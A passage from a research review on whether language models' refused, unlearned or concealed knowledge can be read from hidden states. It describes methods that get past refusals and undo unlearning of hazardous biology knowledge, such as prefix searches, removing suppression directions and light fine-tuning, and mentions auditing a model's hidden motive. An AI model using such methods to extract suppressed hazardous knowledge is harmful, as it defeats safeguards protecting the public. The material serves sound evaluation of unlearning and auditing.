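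Bauer and colleagues also trained better readers. They had another model split the target's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text. The reader had to answer them from the first part's hidden states. Together with other changes, such as reading five layers at once, this raised the score on their tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where guessing scores 0. Scores also rose on a test that uses the same words in different contexts.

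A reader can score higher when it receives more hidden states. On a task about why a model was about to change its mind, the original oracle's score rose from 1.3 to 2.1 out of 5 when it received hidden states from the last 50 tokens instead of only the last one. But hidden states from 50 tokens also make the text much easier to reconstruct, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the reader has extracted more of the target's knowledge.

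Two results are harder to explain by text inversion. In the March tests, researchers steered Qwen3-32B towards talking like a pirate, but so weakly that its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a model that read only the text did not. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted an original model's hidden states from those of a fine-tuned version on the same prompt, which removes much of what the two share, including the text. The oracle's descriptions of the difference helped an AI agent identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, even though the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. Both experiments tested for a broad change in behaviour, which is probably easier to detect than a specific fact.

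### Answers from the reader's own knowledge

Li and colleagues also taught target models facts about fictional people, in three versions. In the first, each person's attributes matched the associations of their name, such as a likely country of origin, and the LatentQA reader named the right country 72 percent of the time. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and the score fell to 3 percent. The reader's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was largely guessing from the names.

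The third version used invented attributes as well as invented people, and no reader got any answers right. This test may be too hard, because the reader would have to write words it had never seen. Karvonen and colleagues used shuffled attributes made of real words, and their more broadly trained readers did get some of the answers. Their 14 percent is therefore a better estimate of what such readers can extract, but it still covers only models of this size and facts that came from fine-tuning.

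In a reversed experiment, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the reader but not to the target. The reader still gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, though it should have scored zero if it only translated the target's hidden states. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even those came from the reader, because the target had never encountered the values.

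Such errors would be hard to notice in an audit of refused information. If the reader knows how a poison works and the target does not, the reader could give a fluent explanation that an auditor would wrongly attribute to the target. In a subtler example from Anthropic, a target may have noticed several things that suggest a user is Irish without drawing that conclusion. An oracle could draw the conclusion itself and report it.

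### Fine-tuning that weakens the reader's refusals

The March researchers also tried activation oracles on the censored knowledge of Qwen3 models. They used three prompts, about the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs. The oracle always distinguished these topics from harmless ones, but a prompt's subject is easy to read from hidden states.

An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation as text did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. On two of the three, it gave more detail about what the model was leaving out. The researchers then asked the oracle the same questions without inserting any hidden states. It revealed censored information more readily than before, and its answers on Falun Gong and Tiananmen were sometimes better than those it gave with hidden states.

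The likely reason is that training a model to answer questions about hidden information also loosens its censorship. Casademunt and colleagues' honesty fine-tuning, which also used conversations about other subjects, had a similar effect. The oracle experiment used only three prompts, too few to measure the size of the effect, but it shows that a revealing answer from an oracle is not enough to establish that the information came from the hidden states.

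In a 2026 blog experiment on harmful requests, a language model trained to read a refusing model's activations produced compliant answers far more often than the refusing model did. It is unclear whether it decoded those answers from the activations or reconstructed them itself.

When the reader model is a fine-tuned copy of the target, its answer can be useful even if the target's hidden states contributed nothing. If the fact was not in the copy's fine-tuning data, it was probably already in the weights the copy shares with the target. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know what the target learned. But in that case the reader model is a jailbroken copy of the target, and the method gives generative rather than representational access. It also cannot show whether the target was using the fact when it refused.

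The hidden motive that the NLA found in Claude Haiku 3.5 raises the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA from the model they were auditing, so the NLA's weights already contained the secret. They did so because an auditor of a commercial model would do the same. They interpret the result as training that brought out the model's latent knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that the method works in an audit, but it does not show how much of the answer came from the hidden states.

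### Blind spots for the secret itself

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that starting from the target or training on its hidden states made a reader worse at finding the target's secrets. They trained Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B with five different secret words, then trained separate activation oracles on hidden states from the different versions, using the same questions and training procedure for every oracle.

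The effect was clearest for models whose fine-tuning data consisted entirely of examples about the secret and that helped the user guess the word. These are the shares of trials in which each kind of reader named the word:

| Source of the reader's training states | Word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| Models with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

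The scores are far above the 21 percent that Karvonen and colleagues reported, probably because many of the hidden states came from replies in which the model was giving clues or thinking about the word. Every reader scored lower on models trained to refuse more strictly, and the differences between readers were smaller.

The blind spot was specific to the word. When a target had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", a reader trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but could still find "moon", and the reverse held for a reader trained on the "moon" model. Possibly, traces of the word were present throughout the reader's training but never helped it answer a question, so it learned to ignore them.

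Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the information reaches the reader but is lost before the output. A linear probe on the reader's hidden states identified the word well above the chance level of 20 percent, though it may partly have recognised which of the five models the states came from instead of the word itself. More convincingly, removing the fine-tuned weights from layers 18 to 23 of the reader raised the probability it gave the right word, while removing them from early layers did not.

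A reader with such a blind spot often gives a wrong word confidently, which limits the common check of repeating a question and keeping answers that agree. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten responses matched. This raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent but left an answer in only 19 percent of cases. The check filters out random guesses but not errors the reader makes every time, and answers from the reader's own memory may also be consistent.

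### The controls a convincing test needs

The first control is to ask another model the same question but give it text instead of hidden states. It needs all the text the target had processed up to that point, because a token's hidden state can contain information from everything before it. In the March tests on why a model was about to change course, a text-only model that saw just the tokens whose hidden states the oracle read got none of 181 cases right. With the user's question added, it got 51 right. The oracle beat both, but its advantage looks much larger when the text-only model doesn't see the user's question.

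Bauer and colleagues tried a stricter comparison, training the text-only model on the same questions as the reader, and it performed about as well as the reader. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and do not regard it as strong evidence. It would be worth repeating, because an untrained copy may do worse simply because it has not been trained on such questions or still refuses to answer them.

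The second control is to ask the reader the question without giving it hidden states from the target. This measures what it can answer from memory and from cues in the question, including anything that fine-tuning has made it more likely to reveal. A reader that always received hidden states in training may not work properly if the placeholders are left empty. Inserting states from an unrelated prompt avoids this problem, and the reader's answer should change if it depends on the hidden states.

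The third control is a reader that lacks the knowledge, which is difficult to arrange for a natural secret. A model from another family might not know the fact, but Li and colleagues found that readers work badly across families. Ministral, trained to read Llama's hidden states, scored between 0 and 20 percent on questions where a Llama reader scored between 41 and 84 percent. Researchers can instead teach new facts to the target alone, as in the experiments with fictional people, provided the answers use words the reader already knows.

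None of the experiments described here combines all three controls with a target that refuses to answer. The censored-topic trial had the first two, but the reader shared the target's knowledge. The experiment with fictional people had the third, but the target did not refuse. A more complete test would teach a model invented facts, train it to refuse questions about them, and read its hidden states with an oracle trained only on the original model. If that oracle clearly outperformed both the text-only model and the same oracle given unrelated hidden states, the difference would measure how much refused information it had read from the target's hidden states.

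## Knowledge that was deleted instead of refused

The models described so far still had the information they withheld. Developers can also try to remove it, in which case a model that fails to answer may have nothing left to recover. There are three main ways to do this:

- Fact editing changes a few weights so that a model stops giving a particular answer to a particular question.
- Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it loses a whole body of knowledge but keeps the rest.
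- Filtering leaves material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result of unlearning as a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. Early methods fell well short of this.

### Edited facts

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tried both approaches on models with deleted facts. They worked mainly with GPT-J, an older open model, and chose factual questions it could already answer with a single token, such as "Spain". To delete each fact, they used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a meaningless reply instead.

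They counted a fact as recovered if it appeared among 20 candidates, because someone who wants a password or an email address can often try several. To read the hidden states, they applied the logit lens to the middle layers. One version collected the most probable tokens, and the other collected the tokens whose probability changed most from one layer to the next. The better version recovered 38 percent of the deleted facts, compared with 29 percent for their black-box method, which sampled answers to rephrased questions.

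Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. A model that has lost a fact but still associates the question with European countries could easily include the right country in a list of 20 candidates. Guessing is less likely to explain the result with a single candidate, where the logit lens still recovered 18 percent.

The edit only had to change the final output, so the old answer could still have a high probability in the middle layers. Patil and colleagues therefore tried an edit that also flattened the logit-lens probabilities in those layers. This cut recovery from hidden states to about 2 percent, but rephrased questions still recovered 28 percent. Including rephrased questions in the edit helped only if the attacker used exactly the same wording.

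Other edits were much easier to undo by reading hidden states. When the researchers replaced the true answer with a specific false one, the logit lens recovered more than 99 percent of the true answers, and rephrasing the question recovered 20 percent. With MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, the two methods recovered 89 and 29 percent on another set of questions. How well each method worked depended largely on what the edit targeted.

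### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to remove whole fields of knowledge. They introduced the WMDP questions together with an unlearning method called CUT, which trains the hidden states directly. They first computed a vector v by taking the hidden state for a prompt that calls the model a novice at some topic and subtracting the one for a prompt that calls it an expert. Training then minimised this loss:

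loss = ‖h′(x) − (h(x) + c · v)‖² + α ‖h′(y) − h(y)‖²

- h is the original model's hidden state, and h′ is the hidden state of the model in training.
- x is text about the hazardous field, and y is ordinary text from Wikipedia.
- c sets how far to push the hidden states towards the novice's, and α sets how strongly to preserve everything else.

In Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. The general MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, but accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4 to 22.9 percent. The method evidently also suppressed harmless knowledge closely related to the hazardous knowledge.

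Both routes then seemed to fail. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the questions to pick the right option from the hidden states. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. The researchers took this as a sign that unlearning had done more than hide the information.

Their jailbreak test was much smaller. They ran an automated search on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, using a 34-billion-parameter model. The search worked on the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Fine-tuning a related 7-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity text did restore the lost performance.

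### Recovering what unlearning had hidden

Łucki and colleagues tested unlearning much more thoroughly, comparing three methods. RMU, a similar method introduced with the same benchmark, pushes hidden states for hazardous text towards a fixed random vector. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model away from the hazardous answers. The third method was ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original Zephyr 7B scored 64.4 percent.

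| Recovery method | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Automated search for a prompt prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing weights tied to the suppression | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

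The researchers found the directions removed in the last row by taking the difference between the original and unlearned models' average hidden states. This requires the original model, so it is useful for testing unlearning but isn't a practical way to get answers. However, removing directions computed from the unlearned model alone still raised RMU's score to between 52 and 55 percent.

Neither one vector per layer nor ten harmless examples can contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. RMU mostly prevented the model from using it, much as refusal training does.

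This also explains why the logit lens failed. RMU changes the early layers to add noise when the input concerns a hazardous topic, and the noise disrupts everything the later layers compute. The answer never forms, so the logit lens has nothing to read, as when the Taboo model refused without representing its secret word. Removing the directions at only the three layers that RMU had changed recovered all the lost accuracy.

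The search succeeded where the earlier one had failed partly because Łucki and colleagues adapted it to RMU, looking for a prefix that would keep the noise from starting and giving more weight to the early tokens. But the prefixes with the highest multiple-choice scores did not always restore coherent conversation, and others produced fluent answers that were often wrong and overconfident. The accuracy of 53.9 percent shows that much of the knowledge survived, but not that a user could get a usable explanation.

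NPO was the hardest to undo, which may mean it removed some of the knowledge. It also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1 percent, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1 percent.

Multiple-choice accuracy remains a common measure of forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) proposes a new unlearning method and uses this measure to compare it with RMU on WMDP. A lower score could result from either deleting the knowledge or suppressing it.

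### A test for missing knowledge

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a way to distinguish the two without trying to recover anything. They call it activation fragmentation, and it has four steps:

1. Collect many questions about a subject, such as Harry Potter, together with their answers.
2. Make a copy of each text with invented names in place of the real ones.
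3. Run the model on both versions and subtract one average hidden state from the other: Δᵢ = h(real text i) − h(renamed text i).
4. Divide these differences into ten groups, average each group, scale the averages to length one, and measure how much their directions vary.

The squared distance between two directions at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they are perpendicular. The spread is the average of this squared distance over all pairs of groups. If a model knows the subject, the real names should shift its hidden states in a consistent direction, so the spread should be low. If the model doesn't know the subject, the differences should scatter.

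The researchers compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 questions about authors invented for an earlier benchmark. The spread was lower for Harry Potter in all ten models they tested, but the gap varied. At layer 18, the spread was 0.42 for Harry Potter and 1.27 for the invented authors in Llama 3 8B, but 1.12 and 1.15 in Qwen2.5 14B.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the Harry Potter questions share a small cast of characters, while the others come from a collection about 200 unrelated authors. Replacing many different names could scatter the differences even if the model knew all the authors. The models also answered only 4 to 32 percent of the Harry Potter questions correctly, so the measure may detect familiarity with the subject rather than knowledge of particular facts. The method also cannot recover answers, because its input already contains them.

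Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, and tried four ways of detecting or recovering the remaining knowledge. Two of them, steering and automated search, appear in earlier experiments. The third put five answered questions about the same subject before the test question. The fourth, membership inference, uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to estimate whether the model was trained on it, so it does not recover an answer.

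| Method | Score | Original models | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Share of five questions answered | 0% | 0% to 100% (average 60%) |
| Steering | AUC, with and without steering | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.95 |
| Worked examples | Change in accuracy | 0 to +12 points | −12 to +8 points |
| Membership inference | AUC | 0.83 to 0.99 | 0.10 to 1.00 |

The paper does not rank the four methods, and their scores are on different scales. By these figures, automated search recovered the most and worked examples recovered almost nothing. However, the search may have supplied part of the answer itself, because it optimised its suffix towards the correct answer's opening words. It also scored zero on every original model, although those models had not unlearned anything. The steering results are more convincing because, after four of the five unlearning methods, steering made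 words from the right answer more frequent in every test, with an AUC of at least 0.62.

The spread also does not reliably predict recovery. A lower spread was associated with more success for worked examples (a correlation of −0.51). This was the only relationship that was both statistically significant and stable when the researchers left out single runs, but it has little practical use because worked examples hardly changed accuracy. For steering and automated search, related measures of scatter showed the opposite pattern, with more recovery when hidden states were more scattered. An auditor therefore cannot yet choose a level of fragmentation above which knowledge counts as deleted.

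### Leaving material out of training

Filtering training data avoids having to find and remove knowledge afterwards. The Chinese company Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that it introduced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but tried to preserve general coding skills.

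On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Filtering thus doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The model could still do most of what the test required, and it outperformed its predecessor.

The remaining score shows that Moonshot weakened the capability without removing it. Much of what remains probably comes from general programming knowledge, which Moonshot kept on purpose. Some may also come from initial pretraining, because *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* (The News International) describes the filtered text as mid-training data, which a model sees later.

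Filtering should work better for isolated facts. A model cannot work out a private person's address the way it can use its understanding of code to work out a vulnerability nobody has described to it. The developer still has to find every copy of the fact, and anyone with the weights can put it back by fine-tuning.

### What a failed attempt shows about absence

When a probe fails, it has not found the answer in the hidden states it read for the researcher's prompts. This is useful evidence about what the model was computing at that moment, but weak evidence about what its weights store. For example, after unlearning with RMU, the logit lens did little better than guessing on a model that still had nearly all the knowledge.

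A failed jailbreak is even weaker evidence that knowledge is absent if the researcher tried only a few inputs. The search by Li and colleagues failed on two prompts, and a better-adapted search later recovered much of the same kind of knowledge. A failure is stronger evidence if the same method works on the original model, as Li and colleagues' method did. The search by Peleg and colleagues did not work on the original model, so its failures are almost no evidence that the knowledge is absent.

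Knowledge may remain in a model even when both routes fail to recover it. Peleg and colleagues tried to remove Llama 3 8B's knowledge of Harry Potter with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less likely. Steering, worked examples and automated search then recovered nothing. But the spread was 0.53, close to the original 0.59, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the knowledge is largely intact. The model may instead still recognize the names but have lost the facts.

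Fine-tuning the model on unrelated material is a stronger test of whether the knowledge was deleted. A model that never learned the hazardous biology could not learn it from ten harmless examples, so if accuracy recovers quickly, that is good evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed. If accuracy stays low after this and a range of other methods, deletion becomes more plausible. The best comparison would be with a model trained from scratch without the hazardous biology, but Peleg and colleagues consider that too expensive for most researchers.

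## When the answer is already in the output probabilities

A model can also write something other than the answer without refusing the question or losing the knowledge. Researchers have used such failures to measure how much more a model's hidden states reveal than its output, and the result depends on what they count as output. The scores that the model gives to all possible tokens contain much more information than the one token it writes. A probe may therefore be more accurate than the written answer without revealing anything that the scores don't.

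### Ranking candidate answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure how well a model knows a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on how one scores the answers. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal computations gives a clearly higher K than any score based on its output probabilities. They tried three output scores:

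- The generation probability is the chance that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- A length-adjusted version takes the geometric mean of those probabilities, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
- P(True) is the probability that the model picks the option "correct" when it sees the question with a proposed answer.

The internal score came from a linear probe that read the model's hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained it on 2,000 questions the model had answered correctly, with one right and one wrong answer to each. They wanted the probe to distinguish between answers to the same question, rather than recognise questions that are easy for the model.

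The test used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each produced 1,000 answers per question, and another model marked them. For 64 percent of questions, the correct answer did not come up, so the researchers added it to the list.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" 1 percent. The list had two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

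The probe had the highest K for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama, where P(True) did much better than the other two output scores.

This is good evidence that these models' hidden states contain more information than the three output scores capture. It is weaker evidence for hidden knowledge as Gekhman and colleagues define it, which requires the probe to beat every possible output score. The probe was the only one of the four methods that learned from labelled answers, so a classifier trained on a combination of output scores might narrow the gap.

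### Answers the models never produced

For 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although it appeared in none of the samples. The probe's training probably made such answers harder to recognize, because its examples of correct answers were ones the model tended to write. The researchers compare the probe here with the generation probability, so it is unclear how many of these answers P(True) would also have ranked first.

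Someone who wants to recover an unknown fact cannot easily use this result, because the probe can only rank answers that are already on the list. These are the average accuracies for different ways of choosing one answer:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Highest generation probability among 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
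| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added to the list | 32.0% |

The probe gained only 1.4 points over the generation probability until the researchers supplied the correct answer.

Black-box methods may also reach some answers that ordinary sampling misses. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked models questions of the same four types, along with a standard set of factual questions, and let them reason in writing before answering. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning consistently raised the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once, in some cases nearly doubling it. Even repeating a meaningless filler sentence in place of the reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the four types from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. Facts the model recalled while reasoning helped further.

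Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They tested whether a model could complete a fact when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do so for 95 to 98 percent of facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 25 to 33 percent of the facts. The researchers suggest that some knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals may need only the right prompt or context. Neither study tested whether reasoning recovers the particular answers that a probe ranks first.

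### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a failure that is easier to trace. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

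A linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. But the scores the model gave to YES and NO nearly matched it. The difference between them is the logit margin:

m = score(YES) − score(NO) = (u_YES − u_NO) · h(L)

Here h(L) is the final layer's hidden state, and u_YES and u_NO are the columns of the output matrix for the two words. If the model has to choose between them, it answers YES when the margin m is above zero. The margin had an AUC of 0.89, so it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones.

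The answers were useless because every margin was above zero. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and in a normal distribution only about two cases in a million would fall below zero. Similarly, everyone passes an exam with a very low pass mark, though the marks still show who did better.

Villuri and colleagues corrected this by counting an answer as YES only if m was above a single threshold, τ. They chose τ using questions from 29 of the 30 logical structures in the 1,200-question set, tested it on the remaining structure, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. τ was about 2.93, so an answer counted as YES only if YES received more than 95 percent of the two words' combined probability. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, but it requires knowing that half of the conclusions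 are valid.

Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and raised accuracy to between 81 and 82 percent. The margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly shifted the model's bias towards YES rather than improving its logic. Written reasoning raised accuracy to 90 percent, higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve.

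The correction does not transfer fully to other wordings of the question. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). An auditor would therefore have to re-estimate the threshold for each prompt.

### The probe's advantage in larger models

The probe added less in larger models from the same family. The advantage in the last row comes from unrounded figures.

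| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing only between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing the two scores avoids this problem too.

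An advantage of 0.008 is small, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero, but both methods were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference. The hidden states can still be useful when the model is wrong. The probe correctly classified 63 percent of the 82 questions the 4B model got wrong.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) found a similar pattern for medical exam questions. The probe beat the model's own probability of answering "yes" by 0.05 AUC in a 2B model and 0.04 in a 4B model. In a 7B and an 8B model, the two scores were within 0.01 of each other. The models came from three families, so size may not be the only reason the gap varied.

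### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may reveal nothing. Measuring the AUC of both the margin and the probe tells them apart:

| Reason | Margin | Probe | What recovers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states |
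| Absent | Low | Equally low | Neither |

The 0.6B model's logic answers were mainly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part that only the probe could read.

The researchers built a maze task to check that the method can also detect when the information is absent. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone didn't indicate whether the statement was true. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe.

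The shorter paths provide this study's strongest evidence for reading hidden states. There, the margin achieved less than half of the probe's improvement over guessing, compared with more than four-fifths on the logic questions. Hidden states seem to add most when a model has worked out only part of the answer.

The categories describe a model's behaviour on a given prompt, not everything it can do. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUC of the 4B model's margin fell to 0.03 for one ordering of the options, which means the margin ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. Changing the threshold can't fix that, but using ordinary words for the options can, without access to hidden states. An answer that looks concealed may therefore become readable with a different prompt.

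"Absent" likewise means absent from the hidden states the probe read. The knowledge may still be in the weights, as it was after unlearning with RMU.

### Ruling out surface cues

A high AUC is convincing only if the probe cannot get the answer from something simpler. Each logical structure appeared in 20 versions on different topics, so with a random split the probe could have learned to recognise the structures. Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training data, and its AUC was at least 0.90 on all 30 structures.

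The wording of the conclusions was a more serious problem. Word overlap with the premises alone gave an AUC of 0.76. A probe trained on the hidden states for the conclusion, with the premises removed, still reached 0.82, because a sentence with an added "not" often looks implausible by itself. On invalid conclusions that swapped the roles of two things, such as "the module builds and the application passes" instead of "the application builds and the module passes", this probe fell to 0.59, while the probe that included the premises scored 0.92. These cases are much better evidence that the model had used the premises.

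Comparing a probe with classifiers that see only the text can change how its results are interpreted. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that saw only the question's text, subject or expected difficulty. Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states improved predictions by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise, when the task was to predict whether an answer would be correct. The improvement was 7.4 points when the task was to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) added requests with misleading wording to a test of whether probes can identify the capabilities that a request calls for. On these requests, the probe's accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94 to 60 percent, but the best text-only classifier's accuracy fell further, from 86 to 39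 percent.

When the probe reads a finished answer, researchers also need to check how well the text itself predicts correctness. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them. Ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness with an AUC of at least 0.95 for the 4B model, while probes reached at most 0.84. The wrong answers were often fragments, which are easy to recognise. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a correct answer from four candidates in 34 of 39 cases, and a method that used only features such as length did so in 35.

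*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own hidden states with another model's as predictors of whether the first model would answer a question correctly. The other model's states usually worked about as well, partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models got right, the first model's own states had an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

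A probe that passes these checks may still not work on new material. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on one medical exam, and its AUC fell by 0.12 on a second set of questions and by 0.21 on a third, where it scored between 0.52 and 0.60. An auditor who could not retrain the probe would therefore probably lose its advantage over the output probabilities.

### Whether the two studies conflict

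Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That seems hard to reconcile with the 40 percent relative gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. On the logic questions, the probe's relative advantage was about 9 percent for the 0.6B model and 1 percent for the 8B model.

A badly placed threshold cannot explain the difference, because K depends only on the order of the scores and stays the same if all of them shift equally. Nor did Gekhman and colleagues leave out the logit margin. They calculated P(True) from the scores of just two option letters, which makes it a direct function of the margin between them:

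P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−m)

P(True) and the margin therefore rank answers identically, and the probe still beat P(True) in all three models.

The tasks are probably the main reason. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, while a question about an obscure author's book requires the model to recall a fact. Ashuach and colleagues' results also suggest that a model's own hidden states matter more for recalling facts than for reasoning.

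The choice of wrong answers also matters. Gekhman and colleagues used answers that the models had produced themselves, such as "BMW", so the output probabilities already favoured many of them. Mishra and colleagues used wrong answers written for exams and found that, for the same Llama 3 8B, the probe did no better than the model's probability of "yes". The option letters may also have made P(True) perform worse, since arbitrary letters caused problems for Villuri and colleagues' models.

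So the two studies are compatible, but the broader claim about earlier work is too strong. Villuri and colleagues tested logic and mazes, not the recall of facts. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), Park, Pyun and Jo also found a gap, with probes identifying the correct option more often than the models chose it. But this comparison cannot show how much of the gap would remain after correcting the models' bias towards certain options.

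### What carries over to refusals

The models in these two studies were not refusing, and nobody had trained them to hide the answers. The bias towards YES was also present in the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, so it did not come from post-training, whereas refusal mostly does. Most of what these studies imply about refused information is therefore inference.

One point does follow from the mathematics of the softmax function. The ratio between the probabilities of two answers, a and b, depends only on their own scores:

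P(a) / P(b) = e^(score(a) − score(b))

If refusal training only raises the scores of words that begin a refusal, the ratio between the probabilities of two possible answers stays the same. Anyone who can see both probabilities can still compare them, even if both are tiny. But if the model refuses without working out the answer, as the Taboo model apparently did, the comparison reveals nothing.

Epifantsev and colleagues took WMDP questions that Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused when they were open-ended, and read its multiple-choice answers from the probabilities of the option letters. The instruction about the answer format reduced refusal more than the list of options did. On questions that the model answered correctly in this format, the instruction cut the probability that a response would open with a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the probability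 of the correct letter. This suggests that the output probabilities contain many of the refused answers once the model attempts the question. The experiment did not train a probe to find the correct option, so it cannot show whether the hidden states contain more.

In Hollinsworth and colleagues' test on hidden goals, output probabilities did about as well as the best type of probe. So when a refused question has a short list of possible answers, an auditor should probably try the output probabilities before training a probe. A probe is more likely to be worth training when the model has to recall a fact. Gekhman and colleagues tested questions of this kind, and their probe ranked answers better than the output probabilities did.

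Worked-example jailbreaks may work partly like the four examples in the logic test, by making an answer more likely without adding to what the model can work out. Nobody has measured this for refused questions. If it is true, these jailbreaks would recover answers that the output probabilities already favour and miss answers like "Volvo Buses" that only the probe ranked first.

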